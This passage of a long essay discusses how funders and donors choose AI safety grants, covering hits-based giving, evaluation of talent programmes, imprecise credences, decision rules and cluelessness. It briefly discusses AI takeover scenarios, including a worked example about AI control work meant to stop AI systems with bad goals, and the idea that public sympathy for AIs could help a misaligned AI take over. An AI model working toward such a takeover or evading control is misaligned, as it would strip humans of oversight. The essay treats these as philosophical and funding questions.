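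He also argues for splitting money between worldviews without comparing them on one scale. Suppose ten people with different values agree on a rule before learning which of them will be rich. If the rich person funds only their own cause, each cause has a one in ten chance of getting 2 units of good, or 0.2 on average. If the rich person splits the money equally, each cause gets 1 unit for certain. Everyone should therefore agree in advance to split the money, although whoever turns out to be rich will achieve half as much for their own cause. This argument suits a disagreement about the moral importance of chickens better than one about the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is largely a question of fact. Also, a funder that already has the money never made such an agreement, so it needs some other reason to split the money.

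Some of Karnofsky's reasons for funding several causes are practical. A funder whose staff know many causes can move money quickly if it changes its mind. It also learns more about its own judgement from several long shots in different fields than from one. If each has a 10% chance of a major success, ten independent long shots have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for deciding how much each worldview should get. It compared grants with cash transfers where it could, and otherwise asked whether a grant was reasonably likely to strengthen an important part of a field. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving said it equalises marginal returns within causes but only "sometimes" across them, and that it still faces zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews.

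Karnofsky didn't recommend diversification to people giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, because they give too little to exhaust the best opportunities in a cause. When a commenter on *Most donors get risk wrong* asked why donors shouldn't give everything to the option with the highest expected value, the author called that approach very defensible.

### Betting on a few large successes

Open Philanthropy's other principle was hits-based giving, the idea that a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. It was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. At an Open Philanthropy event in 2017, Karnofsky compared this to venture capital, where nine investments out of ten might fail and the tenth covers the losses. If only one grant in ten succeeds, that success has to be worth more than ten times the cost of a grant.

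This doesn't by itself require acting on tiny probabilities. A research project can have a 10% chance of producing a useful safety method but only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* is about how often hits-based grants succeed, and its author offered $1,500 for a study of past grants. If the true success rate is 10%, the chance of 29 independent failures in a row is about 5%, so a funder with hundreds of grants could check whether it was that successful. But it would have to identify which grants had succeeded, and unlike a venture capitalist, it couldn't use profits to do so.

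Coefficient Giving cites MATS as an early bet that succeeded. It first funded MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when the programme was a side project run by people connected to a Stanford student initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that a small grant can help start a large organisation, but weak evidence about the funder's success rate, because Coefficient Giving picked the example after it had succeeded. It also doesn't show how much the alumni have reduced the risk from AI.

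### Ranking grants within a cause

GiveWell relies on estimates more openly than any other large funder discussed here. In its current policy, GiveWell (2026) still calls them its most important input, but says they "should not be taken literally". Since May 2026 it has looked for programmes at least six times as cost-effective as its benchmark, the value of the extra consumption that cash brings to people living on $2.15 a day. It uses the estimates mainly to judge whether a programme clears that bar. When two estimates are close, it relies heavily on other evidence. In an older post, GiveWell said it had usually treated differences of at least two or three times as significant.

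Even that margin may be too small. New research led GiveWell to raise its estimate for GiveDirectly's main cash programme to three or four times its earlier value. Few programmes of this kind have better evidence than cash transfers, and a change of that size could move many others across the funding bar.

Coefficient Giving also ranks health and income grants in a common unit. It values a dollar given to someone earning $500 a year at 100 times a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. Open Philanthropy's global health staff, who wrote *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, use rough models to compare a grant's expected benefits with its cost.

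Coefficient Giving publishes much less of its reasoning on AI. In spring 2026 it expected to grant about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money that year. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. To meet the price Linch Zhang was comfortable with, $100 million per basis point, that grant would have to remove 1.6 basis points of risk. The announcement includes no estimate of how this or any other grant would affect risk.

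A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. By one rough count, only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants full-time in March 2026.

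This shortage changes which grants a funder should look at first. Suppose two grants each take a week to investigate. One costs $500,000 and does ten times as much good per dollar as the worst grant the funder would still make. The other costs $20 million and does twice as much. Compared with spending the same money on that worst grant, they add

0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5 and 20 × (2 − 1) = 20,

in units of the good that $1 million does at the margin. A ranking by value per dollar puts the small grant first, but a funder with too few staff should investigate the large one. It needs only a rough idea of each grant's cost-effectiveness to see this, though it does need to be right that the large grant is above the bar.

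Other AI funders make some calculations. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that its managers did explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Each manager often handled similar grants, so repeating the calculation was not always worthwhile. In the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), someone from Longview Philanthropy said that it also uses cost-effectiveness estimates. Longview advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Rough calculations inform some AI grant decisions, but the published evidence doesn't show how often they change one.

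### The dispute over independent evaluation

If funders rely on judgement, outsiders may want evidence that the judgement is good. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programmes that bring people into AI safety, a field that has spent at least $70 million on such work. None had published results for a comparison group, although all reject most applicants and could follow up those who narrowly missed a place. Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their results, and one had published a full cost per outcome.

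MATS was among the most open. Its alumni survey had a 46% response rate, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway. If so, the programme's results may mostly reflect whom it selects.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the main benefit of AI safety work is a reduction in existential risk, which nobody can observe in the near term, and that measurable substitutes may be highly misleading. People in the field disagree, for example, about whether training models on human feedback has made AI safer or more dangerous. Kidd would welcome a capable independent evaluator but thinks it would need scarce expertise in AI safety strategy. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the investigations.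 Another participant wished Coefficient Giving would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million.

Kidd is right that an evaluator can't measure the final outcome, but this limits Coefficient Giving's private investigations as much as it would an independent one. An evaluator could still investigate whether participants would have entered the field without the programme, which is what Thomas-Walters asked.

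Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff for admission, a method called regression discontinuity. Interviewers can't rank such applicants reliably, so the two groups should be similar except that one attended the programme. An evaluator could look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later without disrupting any cohort. But a simple comparison needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share who work in the field. She puts a MATS cohort at 60 people and one at LASR Labs, another research programme, at 12 to 16, so she recommends pooling data across programmes. The method would also miss much of the value if most of it comes from a few outstanding participants far above the cutoff.

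### What funders could measure instead

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* replaces estimates of risk reduction with forecasts of an event that anyone can check. Forecasters estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on a project's new work. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the event is a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation. For the campaign group ControlAI, it is a sitting parliamentarian signing a public campaign statement.

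Forecasters will eventually learn whether they were right, but a probability alone can't rank the projects, because a donor still has to guess the value of each outcome. An 80% chance of a signature could be worth less than a 10% chance that a company changes how it tests its models. Asking for a probability also works poorly for projects that provide a shared workspace or raise public awareness.

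Another approach compares grants with each other. The post *My cost effectiveness unit* measures every option against one that makes the future 1% better for $5 billion, or about $50 million per basis point. Open Philanthropy's last-dollar figure scores 0.0025 on this scale. One example assumes that electing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supports AI safety, would improve the future by 0.25%. A $1 million contribution would then match the unit if it raised his chance of winning by 0.08 percentage points. Some of the post's numbers are placeholders. Errors shared by every option don't affect the ranking, but funders still have to guess how much an election or a research result changes the risk.

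A funder can also review what past grants produced. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, commissioned such a review from the consultancy Arb Research. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp, though Holton's investigation was independent. They conceded that people who moved into safety research after the camp might have done so without it. The review was the only outside assessment that any of the 17 programmes had commissioned and published in full. Kidd thinks that the camp paid for it because its fundraising had mostly failed, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same.

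### Figures for donors

Programmes usually give donors and applicants figures on alumni careers, not on reductions in risk. Recruitment posts were the only place Thomas-Walters found the claim that 90% of LASR's alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, a policy programme, gave its figure of 58 out of 83 alumni in an appeal for donations. Neither organisation had published an impact report. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it did not define an impactful role.

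Donors have little information to help them choose between AI safety organisations. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes about 20 hours of work, done for the crowdfunding platform Manifund, trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of donations to these organisations. The result was a classification of the groups and a list of 13 working on the safety of superintelligent systems. Six of the 13 were seeking donations, and the author was unsure how to rank them. The post asks Open Philanthropy and Longview to publish more of their reasoning, because donors worry that a project without money from a large funder must have something wrong with it. Donors can't tell whether the funder rejected the project, lacked the staff to investigate it or never received an application.

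## Imprecise credences and how to decide with them

The probabilities of an AI catastrophe in the surveys described earlier differ more than a hundredfold, and estimates of what a grant achieves vary at least as much. A donor might conclude that the evidence doesn't support any single number. Some philosophers think the right response to such evidence is an imprecise credence, a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one.

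Suppose a $100 million AI safety programme might lower extinction risk by up to 3 basis points or raise it by up to 1. At 800,000 present lives per basis point, its expected effect ranges from 2.4 million lives saved to 0.8 million lost, depending on which probabilities one uses. The same money spent on malaria nets would save 20,000 lives. A donor with a single probability function can calculate which option is better, but one with a set of functions also needs a rule for choosing when those functions rank the options differently.

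### Why evidence may not fix one number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. He asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. You have no statistics about such bags and no theory of what strangers put in them, so 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%, and more computing power wouldn't help. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would still have an exact probability, but he grants that a range such as 10% to 80% is the natural answer. The economist John Maynard Keynes had denied in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

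A single probability can also hide how much evidence it is based on. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and you know nothing about another. You might give heads a probability of 50% for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) follows the philosopher James Joyce in distinguishing the balance of evidence, which is even for both coins, from its weight, which is much greater for the familiar one. A set of probability functions can represent this difference if they all give heads about 50% for the familiar coin, while their values for the other coin cover everything from 0% to 100%.

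Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes your estimate. If you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head raises your probability of heads from 50% to 67% for the unfamiliar coin, and only from 50% to 50.5% for the familiar one. But this difference gives someone who maximises expected value no reason to prefer a single bet on the familiar coin, and many people do prefer bets with known odds.

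The economist Daniel Ellsberg tested that preference with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the probabilities of red, blue and yellow are r, b and y, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No single probability function fits both preferences, but a dislike of unknown odds would explain them. People may instead suspect that whoever offers a bet knows something they don't, so the experiment is only weak evidence that imprecise credences are reasonable.

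If someone who knows nothing about a quantity treats all its possible values as equally likely, the result depends on the units. Suppose a donor knows only that averting a basis point of risk costs between $10 million and $1 billion. If every cost in that range is equally likely, there is a 9% chance that the cost is below $100 million. The same range can be written as 1 to 100 basis points per $1 billion, and if every value in that range is equally likely, the chance is 91%. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues from this kind of conflict that no single probability function can represent suspended judgement about a quantity. The set of all probability functions over the range can represent it, because the set is the same in either unit.

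Exact inputs can produce an imprecise credence too. Suppose a donor assigns a 60% chance to someone building a dangerous AI system and a 30% chance to the available safeguards being inadequate. The chance of both is 18% if the two are independent, but if the donor has no idea how they are related, it could be anything from 0 to 30%.

### How a set differs from a wide distribution

The top of NunoSempere's range for the cost per basis point was about 700 times the bottom, but the simulation still produced a single mean because it gave a probability to every part of the range. A donor can do the same with the $100 million programme. If every effect from a 1 basis point rise in risk to a 3 basis point fall is equally likely, the expected fall is 1 basis point, or 800,000 lives. The donor then has an exact expected value, 40 times that of nets, despite being very uncertain about what will happen.

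A donor with an imprecise credence has a set P of probability functions. Each function p in P gives an option d its own expected value, E_p(d). One can think of P as a committee whose members each hold a complete and exact set of opinions. The donor gives the members no weights. With a weight μ(p) for each function, the average

p*(X) = Σ μ(p) × p(X)

would be a single probability function again, and the programme would again have one expected value. The earlier calculation that gave the sceptical forecasters 90% of the weight and the concerned ones 10% was an average of this kind. A donor with an imprecise credence denies that the evidence supports a weight of 10% any more than a weight of 1%.

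Let R be the expected fall in risk, in basis points, according to one function in the set. The programme saves 800,000 × R lives in expectation, where R runs from −1 to 3. Assume that trials of malaria nets are good enough that every function gives the same estimate for the nets, 20,000 lives saved. The programme is better if R is above 0.025. About three quarters of the range lies above that point, but this doesn't make the programme 75% likely to be better, because the donor has assigned no probabilities within the range.

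### Four rules for choosing

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several ways to choose with a set of probability functions. The table includes three of them and a fourth that combines the best and worst cases.

| Rule | Test | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case choice (Γ-maximin) | Choose the d with the largest value of min E_p(d) | Nets: 20,000 against −800,000 |
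| Weighted best and worst (α-maximin) | Choose the d with the largest value of α × min E_p(d) + (1 − α) × max E_p(d) | With α = 0.5, the programme: 800,000 against 20,000 |
| Maximality | Reject d only if some other option e has E_p(e) > E_p(d) for every p in P | Either |
| E-admissibility | Accept d if at least one p in P gives it the highest expected value, or ties it for highest | Either |

In the second rule, α measures how much the donor dislikes unknown probabilities. The donor switches to nets once α exceeds about 0.74, so two donors with the same evidence can choose differently if one dislikes unknown probabilities more. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses this rule to study similar choices between a health programme and one that reduces a small or unknown risk of catastrophe.

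Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose the donor can also put half the money into each option, but the extra staff time needed to run two grants reduces the number of lives saved by 1,000. If half the money has half the effect, the split saves 400,000 × R + 9,000 lives. It beats nets when R is above 0.0275 and beats the programme when R is below 0.0225, so neither full grant beats the split under every function, and maximality permits the split. But under each function, at least one of the full grants beats the split, so E-admissibility forbids it. Troffaes notes an advantage of the stricter rule that applies here. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two full grants would save 400,000 × R + 10,000 lives in expectation, 1,000 more than the split under every function.

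Worst-case choice also depends on whether the donor counts the lives each option saves or loses, as in the table, or the total number of people who survive. Suppose the programme helps most under the probability functions that put extinction risk at 20%, and backfires under those that put it at 1%. If the donor counts total survivors, the worst case for both options is the 20% risk, where the programme saves 2.4 million lives and nets save 20,000, so worst-case choice favours the programme. Maximality gives the same answer with either measure because it uses only the difference between the options.

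### Why 1,000 more lives don't settle it

Suppose the net charity finds a way to save 21,000 lives with the same money. If the donor had judged nets and the programme exactly equal, the extra 1,000 lives would make nets the better choice. Under maximality, the donor may still choose either, because the programme is still better if R is above 0.02625 and worse if it is below. Nets would have to save another 2.38 million lives to beat the programme under every function.

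Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening. It distinguishes being undecided between two options from being indifferent, since a small improvement breaks a tie but needn't settle a hard comparison. The donor can still recognise an improvement to a single option. If the programme saved 1,000 more lives, the new version would be better under every function, even though its range, from −799,000 to 2,401,000, overlaps almost completely with the old range. Comparing options properly therefore means subtracting their values under each function instead of comparing their ranges.

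The same feature causes trouble when choices come one after another. A donor about to fund the improved nets may switch to the programme, and then from the programme to the original nets. Maximality permits both switches, but after making them the donor ends up saving 1,000 fewer lives.

### Elga's two bets

Elga uses a related problem to argue that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. Let H be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you bet A and then immediately offers you bet B. You know in advance that you will be offered both and that your opinion about H won't change between the two offers.

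| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

If your credence in H runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality lets you refuse each of them. But if you refuse both, you get nothing, whereas accepting both would have earned you $5 whether or not H is true. Someone who maximises expected value with an exact credence never refuses both, because A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%.

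A donor could face the same choice. Suppose the $100 million programme lowers the risk by 3 basis points if AI improves gradually and raises it by 1 if AI improves suddenly, while a second programme at the same price does the reverse. Together they lower the risk by 2 basis points in either case, which saves 1.6 million lives in expectation. A donor who considers each programme alone may reject both in favour of nets and save 40,000. Buchak argues that aversion to ambiguity can be a good reason to divide money between charities. Putting $50 million into each programme here would lower the risk by 1 basis point in either case, so even a donor who judges options by their worst case should prefer the pair to nets.

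Elga looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves people with imprecise credences some freedom. One candidate is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. If your credence in H is 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you. He finds it odd that evidence too vague to determine a probability of 45% should determine a price of $45. The same objection applies to weighting the best and worst cases equally, which values the programme at exactly 800,000 lives.

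Other candidates make the second choice depend on the first. One proposal is that refusing bet A should narrow your credence in H to between 60% and 80%, but by that reasoning putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain, although your choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Another is that refusing A commits you to a plan to accept B. Elga answers this with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether or not she refused A, so he thinks she can't be rationally required to choose differently in the two cases.

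Elga later withdrew part of the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that worst-case choice escapes it if you look ahead. If you take bet A, you will also take bet B, because adding it raises your worst case from −$5 to $5. If you refuse A, you will refuse B too and get nothing. Foreseeing this, you take A and then B, without needing to commit to a plan. Looking ahead isn't enough under maximality. You may still refuse B after taking A, because A alone could be worth up to $12.50.

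Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. On their view, a rule can reasonably permit refusing both bets, as long as it doesn't require it. A donor can also avoid the problem by comparing complete plans. "Accept both" beats "refuse both" under every function, so maximality rules out refusing both, though the donor then has to stick to the plan they choose. This works fairly well for a funder that sets a whole year's budget at once, but less well for one that decides on each grant as it arrives.

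Even if no satisfactory rule exists, that wouldn't show that the imprecise belief is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning would show that no two goods are incomparable, since incomparable goods cause similar trouble in sequences of choices. Some effective altruists find Elga convincing anyway. One argument holds that impartial altruists have no grounds for preferring any action to another. It needs imprecise credences, so the forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* relies on Elga's paper to dismiss it.

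### When learning makes a credence less precise

The philosopher Roger White devised a different objection. A friend chooses a claim X about which you know nothing. She writes X on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She paints over the coin's markings so you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. It lands with X facing up.

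Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. Writing x for the probability of X, Bayes' rule gives

p(heads | X facing up) = ½x / [½x + ½(1 − x)] = x.

Your credence in X ranged from 0 to 1, so your credence in heads now does too. If the other side had landed facing up, your credence in heads would have been 1 − x, which has the same range. So you know before you look that looking will leave you with no idea whether the coin landed heads. This widening of your credence is called dilation.

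This could happen to a funder too. Suppose the funder thinks two research teams are equally likely to be the better one, and then a reviewer recommends the first. If the funder has no idea how often this reviewer is right, its credence that the first team is better goes from 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%.

Defenders of imprecise credences reply that the side facing up is evidence for anyone whose credence in X isn't exactly 50%. People with different exact credences in X would all give heads 50% before looking and would disagree afterwards, and none of them would have reasoned badly. The credences in the set diverge in the same way.

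White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that if you know what your credence will be after learning something, you should have that credence now. The usual reply is that the two possible results leave you with different sets of credence functions, even though the range for heads is the same. A function that gives heads 90% after one result gives it 10% after the other. Topey finds this reply inadequate. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, he argues that the orthodox theory of imprecise credences leads to inconsistent beliefs if one accepts Reflection, so the theory's defenders need a compelling reason to reject it.

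Dilation can be expensive for someone who follows worst-case choice. Suppose they can win $15 if White's coin landed heads and lose $10 if it landed tails. Before they look, the bet is worth $2.50. After they look, its worst case is a loss of $10, so they will refuse it and get nothing. They should therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. Elga notes in his errata that worst-case choice sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. This is a serious drawback for a funder that pays for research to improve its decisions, and it counts against worst-case choice even though that rule handles Elga's two bets best.

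### Credences that evidence can't narrow

Suppose the programme has only two possible effects, a fall of 3 basis points or a rise of 1, and let g be the probability of the fall. The expected fall is 3g − (1 − g) = 4g − 1 basis points, so the full range from −1 to 3 corresponds to every g from 0 to 1. Now a study produces a result that is ten times as likely if the programme helps as if it harms. By Bayes' rule, g becomes

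10g / (10g + 1 − g).

This still takes every value from 0 to 1. A function that started at 0 stays at 0, and every other new value comes from some starting value. The donor's range stays the same however strong the study is. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

A slightly narrower set avoids the problem:

| Starting range for g | Range after the study | Lives saved by the programme after the study |
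|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | −800,000 to 2.4 million |
| 1% to 99% | 9% to 99.9% | −506,000 to 2.4 million |
| 10% to 90% | 53% to 99% | 884,000 to 2.4 million |

In the last row, the programme beats nets under every function, so all four rules recommend it. In the middle row, a second independent study of the same strength would be enough.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone who starts from total ignorance can't learn from evidence, but thought sets of probability functions close to total ignorance work well enough in practice. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further, denying that a range from 0 to 1 is ever a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to drop functions from the set if they made the evidence extremely improbable. Each of these replies lets the donor learn from evidence, but only after deciding which extreme functions to leave out.

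### Where the set's own edges come from

That decision can determine where the money goes. In the example, one study is enough to make the programme better under every function if the lowest starting value of g is 3.4%, but not if it is 3.3%. Someone who thinks the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% should find it just as hard to defend a lower limit of exactly 3.4%.

One could respond by using a set of sets to represent uncertainty about the limits, but those sets would have edges too. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that one should stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that any formal account of belief is a model, and a model needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. A model for predicting the tides, for example, has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. A set captures the difference between the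 familiar and unfamiliar coins, which a single function used to maximise expected value does not, and a set of sets may add little. This is a reasonable defence when the choice is the same wherever one draws the edges, as it is for a donor who has seen no study and would consider any lower limit below about 26%, but it helps much less when the choice changes between 3.3% and 3.4%.

Some philosophers would make the edges of the set vague. Lyon (2017) also treats credences as vague, and adds a privileged best guess to the set. A donor whose best guess for g was 50% would expect the programme to save 800,000 lives, while still acknowledging that other values are defensible. But if the donor chooses by the best guess alone, the programme again has a single expected value, and the rest of the set doesn't affect the choice.

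## Whether imprecise credences leave AI risk reduction without a verdict

The comparison between a $100 million AI safety programme and malaria nets assumed that nets save 20,000 lives under every probability function in the donor's set. Trials support that figure only for the people who sleep under the nets. The children who survive will work, use resources and perhaps have children, and the effects will continue for as long as there are people. A donor who counts all of these effects may have no adequate grounds to judge whether nets do more good than the alternative. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it probably applies to AI safety too if it applies to nets.

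### When unknown effects cancel out

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, a couple could conceive a child today or tomorrow. Their choice will change who is alive thousands of years from now, but any disaster that might follow from conceiving today could just as easily follow from conceiving tomorrow. The couple can therefore treat the unknown effects as equal in expectation and ignore them. James Lenman thought that such cases undermine attempts to decide by consequences, and Greaves replies that they do not.

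In a complex case, we have reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be better and reasons to expect them to be worse, with no clear way to weigh them. Saving lives with bed nets may speed up economic growth, but may also use up resources or destabilise a country. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

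In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen used imprecise credences to argue that even an easy-looking choice between charities may have no answer. His example compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate it with numbers. A net is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. Granting the wish leaves the chance of running out at 30%, so its expected value is

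1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

If q is the chance of running out after a donation of nets, the nets are worth 10 − 100q + 50(1 − q) = 60 − 150q. Since q could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, their value ranges from 15 down to −60, so maximality permits either donation.

The nets become the worse choice once q exceeds 36%. No single donation could raise the chance of depletion by six percentage points, but the good and bad versions of this future also differ by only 150. If they differed by 9 trillion, a rise of one in a trillion would cancel the nets' advantage of 9. The larger this difference is, the smaller the doubts that can leave the donor without an answer.

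### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni extends this reasoning to all attempts to do good impartially, including work on AI risk. He starts from unawareness, meaning that people can describe some outcomes only coarsely, as in "a misaligned AI takes over", and have not thought of others at all. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up superintelligence so that it could protect humanity from other dangers.

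DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Someone has an impartial reason to prefer A to B only if they can expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they can't expect this. Assigning an exact number or forcing out a best guess would be arbitrary.
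3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

The argument needs its third premise to get from "some choices have no answer" to "none do". A donor who accepts only the other two can still reach plenty of verdicts, as when a single study made the AI programme better than nets under every function in a moderately wide set. DiGiovanni expects criticism of the first premise, or of his case against best guesses, to be more productive. He thinks disputes about the third partly come down to intuitions that are hard to explain, such as those about what past discoveries of backfire risks imply. If he is right, the third premise is the hardest part of the argument to check.

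He supports the third premise by arguing that the considerations people know about are a biased sample. People notice ideas that interest them or make action look worthwhile, and they hear many of these ideas from the same small community. Effective altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then realise that public sympathy for AIs could help a misaligned AI take over. This should probably make you more worried about dangers you haven't thought of, but you have no basis for deciding how much more.

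Many people would go with their best guess. DiGiovanni objects that an intuitive guess is one more piece of evidence, and can't settle the question when it is unclear how to weigh the evidence.

### Why safety work might do harm

Safety research may give false reassurance, speed up AI capabilities, or draw people away from projects that would have reduced the risk more. Kollin and colleagues cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who points to similar problems with other risks. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

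A project that makes an AI takeover less likely also changes which other futures are possible, and some of those might be worse. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, works through an example about AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He considers four futures: rule by AIs that have disempowered humanity, rule by fairly benevolent humans, rule by malevolent humans, and everything else. The effect of AI control work is found by multiplying the change in each future's probability by that future's value, then adding the results.

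In his most favourable case, control work lowers the chance of AI rule by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of benevolent human rule by 1 point, of malevolent rule by 0.1 and of everything else by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the total effect is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

The table gives his three pairs of cases, with the main difference between the cases in each pair.

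| Main difference within the pair | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent human rule is worth 2, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers the chance of AI rule by 0.5 points, or raises it by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| All the probability taken from AI rule goes to benevolent human rule, or only a fifth does | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the first pair, the work has zero expected value when benevolent human rule is worth 1.42, about twice as much as AI rule. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from AI rule goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest goes to futures worth nothing. DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and challenges readers to justify narrower ranges. The example illustrates how the sign of the expected value could change, but it isn't evidence that the ranges have to be so wide.

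The first pair also matters much less to a donor who counts only people now alive. If an AI takeover would kill them, the quality of the civilisation that replaced them is irrelevant to that donor. The donor still has to worry about work that makes a takeover more likely.

The forum post *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (MichaelStJules, 2021) raises a further doubt for donors who care most about preventing suffering. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that killed everyone and had no interest in minds might leave a universe with almost no suffering. Safety work that prevented this would preserve the possibility of futures with far more minds, some of them miserable.

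Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied by comparing AI development to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that wants what people want, and missing the board means an AI with random goals and probably no suffering. Some areas around the bullseye are terrible, because an AI that roughly understands human concerns might get one of them backwards. Byrnes thinks developers will hit the board anyway, so better aim helps. MichaelStJules was not convinced, because an AI closer to human values might also create many more beings who could suffer. They disagree partly about what careless developers would build, and nobody has yet observed this with AI systems this powerful.

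### Whether delay makes a failure worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer a reason to think that safety work is harmful in expectation. They assume that sooner or later an AI system will fail badly, killing at least 10,000 people, and that failures do more damage as AI gets more capable. Safety measures postpone the first such failure, so AI will be more capable when it happens. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't take these measures.

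Suppose there is a 20% chance of a failure each year, and a failure in year t does t units of damage. The first failure comes in year 5 on average and does 5 units of damage. If safety work halves the yearly chance, the first failure comes in year 10 on average and does 10 units. But if failures can happen again and again, the expected damage over 20 years is

0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42 units without the safety work,

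and 21 with it. The argument therefore needs the first failure to matter much more than the later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply to people who hope to learn from failures that the same reasoning applies to each failure in turn. In this example, that reply leaves out how many failures there are.

Their assumption that failure is inevitable is also easier to accept for accidents than for extinction. They doubt that safety work can ever be good enough, because fallible people must carry it out and because preventing all serious harm takes a precision that causing harm does not. But a donor can be almost sure that some AI accident will kill 10,000 people and still put the risk of extinction at 10%. Lowering that risk to 9.8% is worthwhile unless the same work also prevents smaller accidents that would have frightened governments into acting. That possibility gives a donor with imprecise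 credences another reason to include probability functions on which safety work backfires.

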